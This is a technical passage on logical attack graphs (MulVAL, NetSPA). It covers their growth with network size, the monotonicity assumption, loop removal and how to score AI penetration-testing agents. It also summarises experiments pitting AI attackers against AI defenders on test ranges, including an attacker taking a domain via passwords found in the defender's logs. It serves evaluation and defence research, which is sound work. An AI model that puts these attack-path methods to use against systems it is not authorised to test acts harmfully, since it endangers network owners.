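The edges therefore point from each conclusion to its reasons. A logical attack graph is a tuple (*N*ᵣ, *N*ₚ, *N*_d, *E*, *L*, *G*), where *N*ᵣ, *N*ₚ and *N*_d are the sets of derivation nodes, primitive facts and derived facts, *E* is the set of edges, *L* is a labelling function and *G* ∈ *N*_d is the attacker's goal. Every edge runs either from a derived fact to a derivation or from a derivation to a fact. Derived facts are "or" nodes, and derivations are "and" nodes.

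An earlier version of MulVAL listed each attack path separately, and Ou and colleagues saw an exponential blow-up when they ran it on a real network of only 20 machines. The graph's size can stay polynomial even when the number of paths grows exponentially, because paths share nodes.

### The graph of the example network

With *n* front servers and a database server, the attacker can gain *n* + 1 privileges. Each front server has one derivation, from the internet, and the database server has *n*, one from each front server. The logical graph therefore has 2*n* derivations. With twenty front servers, it has 21 privileges and 40 derivations, while state enumeration produces 2,097,151 states.

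MulVAL's own graph is somewhat larger because it treats reaching a service and exploiting it as separate steps. If each host has a single vulnerable service, the graph contains:

| Step | Derivations | Derived facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a front server from the internet | *n* | *n* |
| Exploit a front server | *n* | *n* |
| Reach the database server from a front server | *n* | 1 |
| Exploit the database server | 1 | 1 |
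| Total | 3*n* + 1 | 2*n* + 2 |

The graph also has 4*n* + 3 primitive facts for the connections, services, vulnerabilities and the attacker's location. The total is 9*n* + 6 nodes, or 186 for twenty front servers.

Unlike the other version, MulVAL's graph has a single node for the exploit against the database server, whichever front server the attacker uses. To check whether an agent could have launched that exploit from the file server, a scorer has to look one level further down, at the derivations for reaching the database server.

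### Why the bound is *N*²

A derivation consists of a rule and a value for each of the rule's variables, so the number of derivations depends on how many values the variables can take. The remote-exploit rule has one host variable, so a network of *N* hosts gives at most *c* · *N* derivations, where *c* is the number of ways to fill in the other variables, such as the port and the user. The multi-hop rule has two host variables, H1 and H2, which gives at most *c* · *N*² derivations. No other MulVAL rule has a number of derivations that grows faster than this. If *c* does not depend on *N*, the total number of derivations *D* is O(*N*²).

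Let *m* be the largest number of conditions in any rule. Each derivation adds one derivation node, at most *m* + 1 facts and at most *m* + 1 edges. Since *m* is fixed, the graph has size O(*D*) = O(*N*²).

The exponent comes from the rules and would change with them. Suppose an attacker finds a password on one host, H1, and uses it to log in to H3 from another host, H2:

```
login(A, H3, U) :-
    execCode(A, H1, User1),
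    storedPassword(H1, H3, U),
    execCode(A, H2, User2),
    hacl(H2, H3, tcp, 22).
```

This rule has three host variables, so it can have O(*N*³) derivations, up to a billion for 1,000 hosts. In general, a rule with *k* host variables can have O(*N*ᵏ) derivations.

Splitting a rule can sometimes lower the exponent. In this example, one rule could derive that the attacker knows the password for H3, and another could combine that fact with control of H2. Each would have only two host variables, so the bound would return to *N*². MulVAL's separate step for network access helps in a similar way. If 100 hosts can reach a service with five vulnerabilities, MulVAL needs 100 derivations for access and five for the exploits, whereas a combined rule would need 500.

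The assumption that *c* stays constant can also fail. The multi-hop rule has a variable for the account under which the attacker runs code on H1. If every employee has an account on every machine, the number of accounts rises with the size of the company, and the graph might grow faster than *N*² even with two host variables.

Building the graph takes slightly longer than its size suggests, because the program has to look up each fact. Ou and colleagues stored the facts in a sorted structure, where each lookup among O(*N*²) entries takes O(log *N*) time, so the total time is O(*N*² log *N*). They expected a hash table to bring the total close to *N*².

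### Measurements on up to 1,000 hosts

Ou and colleagues tested MulVAL on simulated networks, using a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory. All the hosts had the same vulnerabilities, each in a service with its own port. They tried four layouts:

- Fully connected: every host can reach every other.
- Partitioned: two fully connected halves of about equal size, with a link between one host in each. The attacker enters through the half that doesn't contain the target.
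- Ring: each host can reach only its two neighbours, and one host faces the internet.
- Star: one central host can reach all the others and be reached from them, but the outer hosts, which include the attacker's machine and the target, can't reach one another.

The fully connected network was the slowest. Its running time grew faster than *N*² but more slowly than *N*³, which Ou and colleagues attribute to slower lookups in large tables. The number of derivations grew as *N*², as the proof predicts, while the number of derived facts grew only linearly. Raising the number of vulnerabilities per host from 1 to 100 made a large difference in small networks and a smaller one in large networks.

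Memory was the tighter limit. Usage grew slightly more slowly than *N*², but with 1,000 hosts the fully connected and partitioned networks almost filled the 1 GB available. The paper describes the tool as able to handle thousands of machines, although the tests stop at 1,000. If memory use grew as *N*², a network of 10,000 hosts would need about 100 GB. Doubling the memory would then allow about 1.4 times as many hosts, whereas for a state graph, which grows exponentially, it would allow only about one more independent exploit.

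In the star network, the number of derived facts stayed the same however many hosts Ou and colleagues added, because the only path to the target goes through the central host. But the attacker could also have taken all the other hosts, since they had the same vulnerabilities and the central host could reach them. A graph built for a single goal can therefore leave out privileges that an agent could gain. To credit an agent for every host it takes, a tester would have to make each host a goal.

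Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL and Sheyner's tool on the same small networks. The times are not directly comparable, because Sheyner's tool ran on an older laptop processor, a Pentium III-M, with a quarter of the memory and a different operating system. But a slower computer can't explain why the running time of Sheyner's tool grew exponentially. MulVAL's running times on these networks were too short to show a trend.

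### Loops

Logical graphs often contain loops. Suppose the front servers in the example network could attack each other. The attacker could then obtain W through F and F through W, so each privilege would have a derivation that depends on the other. Tabling stops XSB from running forever, but both derivations still appear in the graph.

Whether a loop contains useless edges depends on the rest of the network. If the internet can reach both servers, both derivations are useful because the attacker can take the file server and then the web server, or the reverse. If the internet can reach only the file server, the derivation of F from W is circular, because an attacker who holds W must already have taken F.

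A standard way to remove loops is to explore the graph depth-first and delete any edge that leads back to a node on the current path. Ou and colleagues show that this can delete the wrong edge. If the search goes from D to W and then to F, it deletes the edge from F back to W. If it visits F first, it deletes the edge from W to F, which is the useful one when only the file server faces the internet. When both servers face the internet, the search deletes a useful edge in either order.

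Ou and colleagues propose a more careful test. For an edge from *u* to *v*, the test removes *u* from the graph and checks whether the attacker can still obtain *v*. If not, *v* depends on *u*, so *v* can't be a reason for *u*, and the edge is useless. Testing every edge takes time at most quadratic in the size of the graph. The graph can have size *N*² for *N* hosts, so testing them all could take *N*⁴ operations, or 10¹² for 1,000 hosts. Ou and colleagues left this step for future work.

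For scoring, labeling useless edges might be better than deleting them. An agent that already controls both servers can still exploit the file server from the web server. The step works but gains nothing, and if its edge were missing, a scorer would wrongly classify the step as impossible.

### NetSPA

While Ou was developing MulVAL, a group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory was working on NetSPA (Network Security Planning Architecture), which also relies on an attack having the same effect whenever it happens. *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) describes four kinds of graph that keep different amounts of detail.

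A full graph shows every order in which the attacker can compromise the hosts. If all *H* hosts can attack one another, the graph grows as *H*!, so ten hosts give more than three million nodes.

A host-compromised graph shows only one path to each host. Building it takes O(*H*²) time, given which hosts can reach which others. For the example network, it would show an attacker compromising the database server from one front server and omit the other *n* − 1 ways to do so.

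A predictive graph keeps enough paths to show the effect of patching any set of vulnerabilities. The program builds it like a full graph, but skips an exploit if the attacker could have used it earlier on the same path. Without firewalls between the hosts, this takes O(*H*² log *H*) time.

Firewalls can make predictive graphs much larger. If an attacker can compromise any of several hosts behind a firewall and continue from each, the graph repeats all the later steps under each host. Lippmann and colleagues call this a firewall explosion. In one simulated network of about 1,000 hosts, they added 35 vulnerable hosts at such a point, where there had been only one, and the graph grew from 513 nodes to 18,398.

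They also construct a worst case with two firewalls in a row and six hosts behind each. Only three of the six can be attacked through the firewall, and only the other three can attack through the next one. The predictive graph has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes for 12 hosts, and each further firewall multiplies the last term by nine. A logical graph doesn't repeat nodes. If hosts behind the same firewall can all attack one another and no host can attack outwards, the logical graph of this network has 12 privileges and 3 + 30 + 9 + 30 = 72 derivations. A third firewall with six hosts behind it adds 39 derivations, while the predictive graph grows to 1,092 nodes.

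To avoid the explosion, a node-predictive graph groups hosts that the attacker can compromise from the same places and with the same level of access, and treats each group as a single host. This can make the graph much smaller, but it no longer shows which host in a group makes the next attack possible. A scorer therefore couldn't use it to tell whether an agent had compromised the right host.

NetSPA handled far larger networks than MulVAL did in 2006, on a slower Pentium 4 with the same amount of memory. On a network without firewalls, it took 1,166 seconds to work out the connections and build the graph for 128,000 hosts, of which 5% could serve as stepping stones. Half as many hosts took 292 seconds, which fits quadratic growth. A network of 40,017 hosts with firewalls and subnets, where the attacker could compromise about half the hosts, took 2,899 seconds. NetSPA never used more than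 250 MB. Lippmann and colleagues also ran it on three real networks of 200 to 3,400 computers, and each run took a few minutes.

Part of the predictive graph's advantage comes from omitting some working attack routes. On a network without firewalls, the attacker can exploit the hosts directly, so the graph leaves out the same exploits launched from hosts already taken. An agent that took one host and attacked the next from there would be following a working route that isn't in the graph. MulVAL keeps all of these derivations, which is why its graph grows as *N*².

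NetSPA also models fewer kinds of attack. It leaves out the case described by the three-host rule above, where an attacker steals a password on one host and uses it on another that the first host can't reach.

Another part of the advantage comes without losing any detail. Hosts in the same subnet often have identical connections because the firewall treats them alike, so NetSPA works out the connections once for each group. For two subnets of 200 hosts, with one open port per host, this can reduce 160,000 entries to as few as 800.

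*Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski, 2006) introduced the multiple-prerequisite graph, which grows almost linearly with the size of a typical network. Their prototype processed complex simulated networks of more than 50,000 hosts in under four minutes. According to their patent, *Generating a Multiple-Prerequisite Attack Graph*, the graph has nodes for the attacker's access to hosts, for prerequisites and for individual vulnerabilities. Edges lead from access to the prerequisites it satisfies, from prerequisites to the vulnerabilities the attacker can then exploit, and from vulnerabilities to the new access they give.

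Prerequisite nodes can make a graph much smaller if hosts share them. Suppose 1,000 hosts in one subnet can all reach one another, and each has one vulnerability. A graph that connects every source directly to every target needs almost a million edges. If every host instead connects to one node for "can reach this subnet", and that node connects to the 1,000 vulnerabilities, the graph needs only 2,000 edges and still shows that any host can attack any other.

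The same idea would work in Datalog, so logical graphs could also avoid MulVAL's quadratic growth. One rule could derive that the attacker controls some host in a group, and another could derive which services that group can reach. With *g* groups and each host in one, the two rules would have on the order of *g* · *N* derivations instead of *N*².

### Recent timings

Researchers still choose MulVAL for new work. *ATAG* (2025), which uses it to analyse attacks on AI-agent applications, cites a comparison of seven tools that found MulVAL the most extendable and scalable. Timings on modern computers are scarce. Stevanovic and Wachter report that, on their web-hacking tasks, the whole process took a median of 24.9 seconds. MulVAL's reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds, while scanning the target and turning the results into facts took a median of 12.4 seconds. They did not test how these times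 change with the number of hosts, so the 2006 measurements remain the better guide to how running time grows.

A network the size of the 46-host range on which Tung and colleagues tested Cochise has only 2,070 ordered pairs of different hosts, so a graph that grows quadratically with the number of hosts is still small. Supplying the right facts and rules is harder. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (2026) points out that logical attack graph tools need both already in a structured form, and proposes a way to extract the rules automatically from written reports of real attacks.

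## What does the monotonicity assumption leave out?

Monotonicity leaves out every way an attacker can lose something during an attack. An exploit can crash a service that a later exploit needs, and a defender can change a stolen password or close the connection the attacker was using. Logical graphs don't represent these losses, so they can include routes that don't work on the real network.

### What the assumption guarantees

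Let a state *s* be the set of facts that currently hold. These include the attacker's privileges and conditions such as "the web service is running". In general, an exploit *e* has four parts:

- *pre*(*e*): the facts that must hold before it can work
- *neg*(*e*): the facts that must not hold
- *add*(*e*): the facts it makes true
- *del*(*e*): the facts it makes false

The attacker can carry out *e* in state *s* if *pre*(*e*) ⊆ *s* and no fact in *neg*(*e*) holds in *s*. If *e* succeeds, the state becomes (*s* \ *del*(*e*)) ∪ *add*(*e*). A model is monotonic if *neg*(*e*) and *del*(*e*) are empty for every exploit, so exploits only add facts and never require a fact to be absent.

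In a monotonic model, gaining privileges never rules out a step the attacker could already take. If the model allows step *e* in state *s*, and state *t* contains everything in *s*, then *pre*(*e*) ⊆ *s* ⊆ *t*, so the attacker can also carry out *e* in *t*.

This is why a program that constructs a logical graph can keep marking facts without ever removing a mark. Let *F* be the set of marked facts when the program stops. *F* contains every fact that any route can attain, by induction along the route. Take a route *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ through states *s*₀, …, *s*ₖ. The program marks the facts in *s*₀ at the start, so *s*₀ ⊆ *F*. If *s*ᵢ₋₁ ⊆ *F*, all the preconditions of *e*ᵢ are marked, so the program must also have marked *e*ᵢ and its postconditions. Therefore *s*ᵢ ⊆ *F*.

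Conversely, an attacker who runs the exploits in the order the program marks them, and loses nothing on the way, ends up with exactly *F*. This order is a possible route because the program marks an exploit only after marking all its preconditions.

The order of the steps doesn't matter either. If two runs of the program mark exploits in different orders and end with *F* and *F*′, some route attains each set, so each set contains the other. For the same reason, all of *F* remains attainable from every state on every route, so the attacker can never reach a dead end. A scorer relies on this when it concludes that an agent that stopped after taking the file server could still have reached the database.

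### A goal that only looks attainable

Suppose host A runs a service S. Exploit X uses S to give the attacker an ordinary user's shell on A, but it also stops S. Exploit Y uses that shell to send S a malicious request, which gives the attacker administrator rights, the goal. There are no other exploits, the shell doesn't have the rights to restart S, and nobody else restarts it.

| Exploit | Needs | Adds | Removes |
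|---|---|---|---|
| X | S is running | Shell on A | S is running |
| Y | S is running; shell on A | Administrator rights on A | Nothing |

At the start, S is running and X is the only possible exploit. After X, the attacker has a shell but S is down, so Y can't work. A state graph would have two nodes, one arrow and no path to the goal.

A logical graph cannot record what X removes. The program marks "S is running", then X and the shell. "S is running" stays marked, so the program also marks Y and the administrator rights. The graph therefore shows the goal as attainable by X followed by Y, but nobody can follow that route because X stops S and Y needs S to be running.

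Exploits often stop the program they attack. Sheyner and Wing describe an attack on Microsoft's web server program that stops the program. Saha (2008) notes in *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis* that buffer overflows, which send a program more data than it has room for, typically end the service they attack.

### Which losses a model can absorb

Many losses do no harm to the graph, because the attacker can avoid them or recover what they lost.

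| Loss | The graph is still right if | The graph is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed service | The service restarts by itself, or the attacker can first finish everything that needs it | The crash is a side effect of the only way in |
| Lost session | The attacker can repeat the exploit that opened it | The exploit works only once, for example because it crashes its target |
| Locked account | The lock expires during the test | Only an administrator can lift the lock |
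| Changed password | The attacker can obtain the new password too | The attacker has no way to learn the new password |
| Altered firewall rule | The change only opens connections, and the model has a rule for it | The change closes a connection that a later step needs |
| Eviction by a defender | The attacker can return the same way | The defender has closed the way in |

MulVAL usually handles crashes by assuming that the attacker avoids causing them. For example, an attacker might be able either to crash a file server or to plant a malicious program there for someone to run. The rule for planting the program leaves out the possible crash, which is reasonable because a sensible attacker would not cause it. With X and Y, the attacker has no such choice.

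Exploits that need the absence of something are easier to handle. Suppose a malicious program runs only on hosts without antivirus software. The model can include "no antivirus on this host" as an ordinary fact, which holds if the scanner found none or if the attacker has gained the rights to switch it off. The exploit then depends on the presence of a fact, so the model stays monotonic.

An attacker who takes over a firewall can change its rules to block connections or open new ones. Lippmann and Ingols point out that Ammann and colleagues' method can't model these changes, because it works out in advance which hosts can reach which others. If the attacker opens a connection, the graph misses a real route. The monotonicity assumption doesn't cause this omission, since opening a connection only adds a fact. A rule that derives new connections from control of the firewall would let the graph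 include the route.

An agent that guesses too many wrong passwords can lock an account that it could have used later with the right one. Account lockouts are hard to represent in attack graphs because the loss comes from a failed step, and the graphs normally describe only what happens when an exploit succeeds. In AEGIS's model, a failure leaves the attacker's position unchanged.

Lost sessions also occurred in AEGIS's tests. They usually delay the attacker and add a few extra steps. A monotonic model can account for them by defining a privilege as something the attacker can regain at will, as long as the exploit is repeatable. An active defender is the hardest case to model, because the losses depend on what the defender notices and how quickly they respond.

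### Do all attacks have a cause in the configuration?

Ou and colleagues thought that most of these problems disappear if attacks are described without their low-level details. They argued that nearly all attacks, monotonic or not, have their root cause in the network's configuration, so a logical formula over configuration facts can express when an attack is possible. Non-monotonic attacks can then be treated as monotonic. In their experience, no attack had caused problems for this approach.

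Such a formula does exist for the counterexample. Let *x* and *y* stand for the vulnerabilities that X and Y exploit, and *r* for "S restarts automatically". Let *z* stand for a vulnerability that would give the attacker the same shell without stopping S. The goal is attainable exactly when

*y* ∧ (*z* ∨ (*x* ∧ *r*)).

A logical graph built from ordinary rules uses *y* ∧ (*z* ∨ *x*) instead. Ou and colleagues are therefore right that the configuration decides the outcome, at least when nobody is defending the network. But rules written for one exploit at a time may not combine into the right formula. Somebody has to notice that X interferes with Y, and the scanner has to detect whether S restarts.

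A rule writer who does notice could split the shell into two privileges, "shell on A while S is running" and "shell on A after S has stopped", and make Y require the first. This works well for one service. But if later steps depend on *k* services, each either running or stopped, the shell may need 2ᵏ versions, and the logical graph starts to list combinations of states as a state graph does.

Ou and colleagues wanted to help administrators find misconfigurations, for which a false route does little damage. An administrator who reads that X and Y lead to the goal will patch at least one of the vulnerabilities, which is worth doing anyway. But someone who scores an agent against the same graph would expect it to achieve an unreachable goal.

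### Rules that allow for losses

In 2005, Swarup, Jajodia and Pamula proposed writing each attack as a rule that changes the state, so that it could remove facts as well as add them. They gave efficient algorithms for sets of rules that don't interfere with one another, and a series of optimisations for other sets. Saha objects that their graph, being of the same type as Sheyner's, grows exponentially with the size of the configuration, and that they report no experiments.

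It makes sense to treat interference separately, because most exploits on a typical network probably don't remove anything that another exploit needs. If no exploit requires the absence of a fact, an attacker can carry out these non-interfering exploits as soon as they become possible, without blocking any later ones. A program then only has to try different sequences of the interfering exploits. If each is used at most once, three interfering exploits give 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 sequences and ten give almost ten million, however many non-interfering exploits the network has.

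Saha's own repair keeps MulVAL's logical graph but allows the word "not" in its rules. The counterexample could then look like this:

```
shell   :- vulnerableX.
stopped :- vulnerableX.
root    :- shell, vulnerableY, not stopped.
```

The program derives that S can stop, so it does not derive administrator rights (root). This is the correct answer, but the method can fail if the attacker has a choice. Suppose the network also has the vulnerability *z*, which gives the shell without stopping S:

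```
shell   :- vulnerableZ.
```

The attacker can now use this exploit, skip X and reach the goal through Y. But the program still derives "stopped" because X is still possible, so it rejects the goal. The repair removed a false route but now makes the program miss a real one. In Datalog, "not stopped" means that the attacker has no way of stopping S. The rule should instead require that the attacker can get the shell without stopping S, which a simple "not" in Datalog can't express.

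The same problem affects an example that Saha uses to motivate the extension. In it, an attack is feasible if a service has not terminated, and the service terminates if a buffer overflow against it is possible. Under these rules, the attack is infeasible whenever the overflow is possible, even though an attacker could often carry out the attack first and cause the overflow later, or never.

Saha also requires stratified negation, which means that no fact may depend, directly or indirectly, on its own negation. This rules out some realistic pairs of exploits. If two exploits each stop the service the other needs, the attacker can carry out either but not both. Rules written with "not" would make each exploit possible only if the other were impossible, which is circular.

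Negation works better for conditions that the attacker can't change, such as a fixed access policy. Ordinary MulVAL can report that a negated condition holds, but if the condition depends on other rules, the graph doesn't show why. Saha's main contribution here is to explain such failures, by modifying MulVAL's logic engine to record failed derivations as well as successful ones. When a user isn't barred from writing to a Windows file, for example, the graph can show whether that's because no ban exists or because an entry that allows writing comes before the ban. A tester could use the same feature to check why the graph leaves out a privilege.

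### Which way the error runs

Now suppose that all the facts are right and the rules include every exploit with its correct preconditions and postconditions, except that the builder has dropped *neg* and *del*. The first half of the proof still works, because removing facts in the real network only makes the real states smaller, so they still lie inside *F*, and dropping a requirement never makes an exploit impossible. The graph therefore contains every real route, which makes it complete. The second half fails because an earlier step may remove what a later step needs, so the graph might not be sound.

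*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) calls the assumption a "delete-free relaxation", a term from automated planning. It is a relaxation because the simplified problem is never harder for the attacker than the real one.

The errors in each score are therefore predictable. A scorer that checks whether each attempted step was valid will never reject a step that worked. But if an agent uses X and then tries Y, the graph shows both as possible, so the scorer will record the failure as poor execution. If the network also has the vulnerability *z*, the agent's real mistake was choosing X, which ruined its chance of reaching the goal, but the scorer will count that step as a success. Checking each precondition on the running network just before the attempt would show that Y was impossible, but not that choosing X was the mistake.

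Coverage, the share of attainable privileges that the agent gained, will be either correct or too low, as it is whenever the graph lists an exploit that doesn't work. In the counterexample, a flawless agent gains one of the two listed privileges, so it scores 50%.

Even a graph that lists only attainable privileges can set an impossible target, because an attacker may be able to gain each privilege but not all of them together. Suppose a network has *m* pairs of exploits, and each exploit in a pair stops the service that the other needs. All 2*m* privileges are attainable, but a flawless agent can gain only *m* of them, so it again scores 50%.

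If all agents attack the same range from the same starting state, their coverage scores have the same denominator, so the error doesn't change their ranking. But it does distort comparisons between ranges. An agent may appear to do worse on one network than on another only because more of the privileges listed for the first are unreachable.

The shortest route in the graph can be shorter than the shortest real route, but never longer. Suppose the attacker can also obtain the shell with two other exploits that leave S running. The shortest real route then takes three steps, but the graph still lists X followed by Y, which takes two. An agent that took the shortest real route would score 2/3, or 67%, for efficiency. The graph also omits the steps needed to repeat an exploit after losing a session, because a fact in the graph stays true once it becomes true.

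If an agent succeeds at a step that the graph rules out, or reaches the goal in fewer steps than the graph's shortest route, the tester should look for a missing fact or rule, or for a change someone made to the network during the test. The monotonicity assumption can't explain either result, because it only leaves out losses of capabilities the attacker had gained.

### What happens when someone defends the network

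*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared AI attackers on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could add firewall rules, change passwords, stop programs and isolate hosts. In the main comparison, both sides used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source range platform. Each session there lasted an hour, and the attacker had to collect flags, pieces of data that prove it reached a certain place. The other two came from CYBER RANGES, a company that some of the team work for. On those networks, the measure was how many hosts the attacker gained full control of. The defender there had a 30-minute head start, a description of the network and administrator passwords for every host.

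| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small MHBench network, 6 hosts | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one host defended; none with all defended |
| Large MHBench network, 30 hosts | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags with one host defended; none with all defended |
| Company network, 13 hosts found | 11 hosts in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 hosts in 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Military exercise, about 15 hosts | 16 hosts in about 48 hours over several sessions | No hosts in 6 hours 53 minutes |

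The 16th host in the military exercise belonged to the simulated enemy's own equipment, which the attacker discovered along the way.

The attacker lost few privileges in the MHBench experiments, so the results are weaker evidence against monotonicity than they appear. When a single defender controlled the small network, it secured all six hosts within three minutes, whereas the attacker had needed 29 minutes to get its first flag with no defender present. On the large network, the defenders made every server unreachable before the attacker could establish itself. A logical graph generated after these changes would have correctly shown no routes. Making every server unreachable would also make the network hard for a company to use.

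A graph would also have shown the routes that the weaker defence left open. On the small network, the defender protected one of two web servers. The attacker broke in through the other, which had the same vulnerability, and used stolen login keys to reach all four databases. On the large network, protecting one web server left nine others with the same vulnerability. In one run with a single defended host, the attacker collected 21 flags, one more than without a defender, so differences of a flag or two are probably due to chance.

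The company network is better evidence because the defender acted during the attack, changing all the passwords in the domain (the group of centrally managed accounts and machines), removing a user from the administrators' group and blocking the attacker's address. The attacker still took over the domain, but needed about three times as long. A graph of the original network would have correctly shown that the attacker could reach the goal, but it would have included passwords that no longer worked.

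The drop from 11 hosts to 6 is less convincing evidence of the defender's effect than the delay. In another session without a defender, the attacker also took only 6 hosts, because several workstations crashed. Crashes alone can evidently reduce the number of hosts an attacker takes as much as a capable defender does. This matters for ordinary ranges, where no defender is present but software can still fail.

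In the military exercise, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out completely 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get around the block. However, the comparison with 48 undefended hours exaggerates the difference, because the attacker took only three hosts in its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also repeated the exercise with a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender. It put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they did nothing to stop the attack, but the attacker still took no hosts in 4 hours 39 minutes. The researchers attribute this to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place.

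The paper's main claim is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range omits the weaker defences. With one host defended, the attacker still collected 60% to 70% of the flags on the two MHBench networks. When alias2-mini defended the company network, the attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as without a defender. The attacker was also noisier than instructed, so the results probably overstate how easily a defender would detect a careful intruder.

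A defender can also create new routes. On the company network, the defender left factory passwords on the monitoring system, which recorded the commands the defender used to change the other passwords. The attacker logged in, found a new administrator password in those records and used it to take over the domain. In an earlier run, the attacker shared a machine with the defender and read administrator passwords in the defender's instructions. Neither source of passwords existed before the defender arrived, so a graph of the original network would have missed both routes. Dropping losses is therefore guaranteed never to hide a real route only if the rules also cover everything a defender's actions might add.

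A tester could record each change the defender makes and update the graph. Saha's extension includes an algorithm for such updates. In tests on simulated networks, updating the graph after removing up to 100 connections took at most 0.6% of the time needed to rebuild it. Updating it after adding connections took between 8% and 73% of the rebuild time, depending on the layout.

With an updated graph, a scorer could judge whether each step was possible when the agent tried it. Coverage would still be hard to define, because the privileges an agent can attain would depend on whether it reaches them before the defender blocks the path to them.

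## Which scores are easy to compute once the graph exists?

With a logical graph, a program can easily check an agent's steps and list the privileges the agent could have gained. Finding the route with the lowest total weight is NP-hard, even though the graph is small, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. In a state graph, that route is easy to find if the graph fits in memory.

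In the table below, *S* is the size of the state graph and *G* is the size of the logical graph, counting both nodes and edges.

| Scorer's question | State graph | Logical graph |
|---|---|---|
| Was this step possible? | One lookup | A few lookups |
| Which privileges are attainable? | Linear in *S* | Linear in *G* |
| What are all the routes? | Can be exponential in *S* | Can be exponential in *G* |
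| What is the cheapest route? | Slightly more than linear in *S* | NP-hard |
| What is the smallest set of exploits to block? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Checking steps and coverage

A program can check a log against a state graph by tracking the agent's current node and looking for an outgoing edge that matches the next exploit. With a logical graph, it tracks the facts that hold so far, finds the derivation for the attempted step and checks each of its conditions. If no rule has more than *m* conditions, a log of *L* attempts takes about *m* · *L* lookups.

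The program can also find steps that contributed nothing to the goal. It works backwards through the log from the goal and keeps only the exploit that first gave the agent each privilege it needed. For example, if the agent reached the database server from the web server, the program discards an earlier exploit against the file server. The steps it keeps may not be the fewest that would have worked, but finding them takes one pass through the log.

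Coverage is just as easy to compute, because the marking process can find every attainable privilege in a logical graph while following each edge only once. In a state graph, the program would have to collect the privileges from every state.

The state graph has one advantage for coverage, because it shows which privileges an attacker can hold at the same time. If some exploits rule each other out, a scorer could divide by the largest number of privileges in any single state, so that a flawless agent would get 100%.

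### Listing every route

Suppose 20 hosts stand in a line, and each has two vulnerabilities, either of which the attacker can exploit from the previous host. If states record only which hosts the attacker holds, the state graph has 21 states and 40 edges. The logical graph has 20 privileges and 40 derivations. But the attacker chooses between two exploits 20 times, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 routes to the last host.

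Ou and colleagues ran into this problem when MulVAL's early path generator became intractable on a network of 20 machines. A program can also list the routes in a logical graph by exploring it depth-first, but the list is no shorter. A graph in a later Swedish test had almost 500,000 routes.

Scorers usually don't need to compare an agent's route with the list of all routes. If the agent reached the goal and every successful step was possible, its log contains a working route.

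Counting routes can also be much easier than listing them. If a state graph has no loops, a program can work backwards from the goal and find the number of routes from each state by adding, for each outgoing edge, the count for the state that edge leads to. For the line of 20 hosts, this takes about 40 additions.

### The cheapest route

To measure efficiency, a scorer compares an agent's route with the best possible route. The comparison might use the number of exploits, the time they take or the number of alarms they set off.

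In a state graph, this is an ordinary shortest-path problem. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, repeatedly extends the shortest path found so far. Running it backwards from the goal states gives the remaining distance from every state, so the scorer can look up how far the agent was from the goal at any moment.

For a logical graph, the obvious method is to work out a cost for each fact. Configuration facts cost nothing. The cost of a privilege *f* is the cost of its cheapest derivation, including everything that derivation needs:

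cost(*f*) = min over derivations *d* of *f* of [ *c*(*d*) + sum of cost(*g*) for each *g* that *d* needs ],

where *c*(*d*) is the cost of carrying out the step itself.

This formula can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker wants to decrypt a backup, which requires control of two servers, A and B. The attacker can take each one directly at a cost of 4, or first take a management server, C, at a cost of 5, after which A and B cost 1 each. The decryption itself is free.

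| Privilege | Directly | Through C | Cost by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | – | 5 |
| A | 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 |
| Goal | – | – | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The true minimum is 7 (5 + 1 + 1), because the attacker can take C once and use it for both A and B. The formula adds C's 5 separately to A and to B, so the route through C isn't the minimum for either. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the true minimum in a state graph because each state includes whether the attacker already holds C.

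An agent that took the route through C would have an efficiency of 8/7, or 114%. The error grows with the number of servers the goal requires. With ten servers like A and B, the formula gives 40, but the route through C totals 5 + 10 = 15, so the best agent would score 267%.

### Why shared steps make the problem hard

In the example, a program could try the route with and without C. But with *k* steps that might be worth sharing, there are 2ᵏ combinations to try.

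Suppose an attacker needs several secrets and wants to break into as few servers as possible. Each server holds some of the secrets, and several servers may hold the same one. This is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Given a collection of sets, it asks for the smallest selection that includes at least one member of each. Here, each set contains the servers that hold a particular secret. The logical graph is small, with one exploit for each server and one derivation for each copy of a secret, but finding the route with the fewest exploits means solving this problem.

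The difficulty disappears if no step needs more than one privilege. Steps may still need any number of configuration facts, because those add nothing to the score. Each step then leads from one privilege to another, so Dijkstra's algorithm works directly on the logical graph. The example network meets this condition.

In the example that Ou and colleagues use to introduce logical graphs, an attacker goes through a web server and a file server to a workstation, and no derivation depends on more than one derived fact. If every rule application counts as a step, the route through the file-sharing protocol takes five steps and the route that exploits the file server takes seven. When every rule in a range depends on at most one derived fact, an exact efficiency score for any single goal is quick to compute. Rules that combine privileges, such as using a password from one host to log in from another,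 can make the problem hard.

Finding the attack with the lowest total weight can also be hard when it must collect several flags, because the paths to different flags may share steps. When no step needs more than one privilege, a program can compute the lowest-weight way to collect each subset of the *r* flags from the results for smaller subsets. It checks on the order of 3ʳ combinations for each privilege in the graph, which is 729 for six flags but about 2 × 10¹⁴ for thirty.

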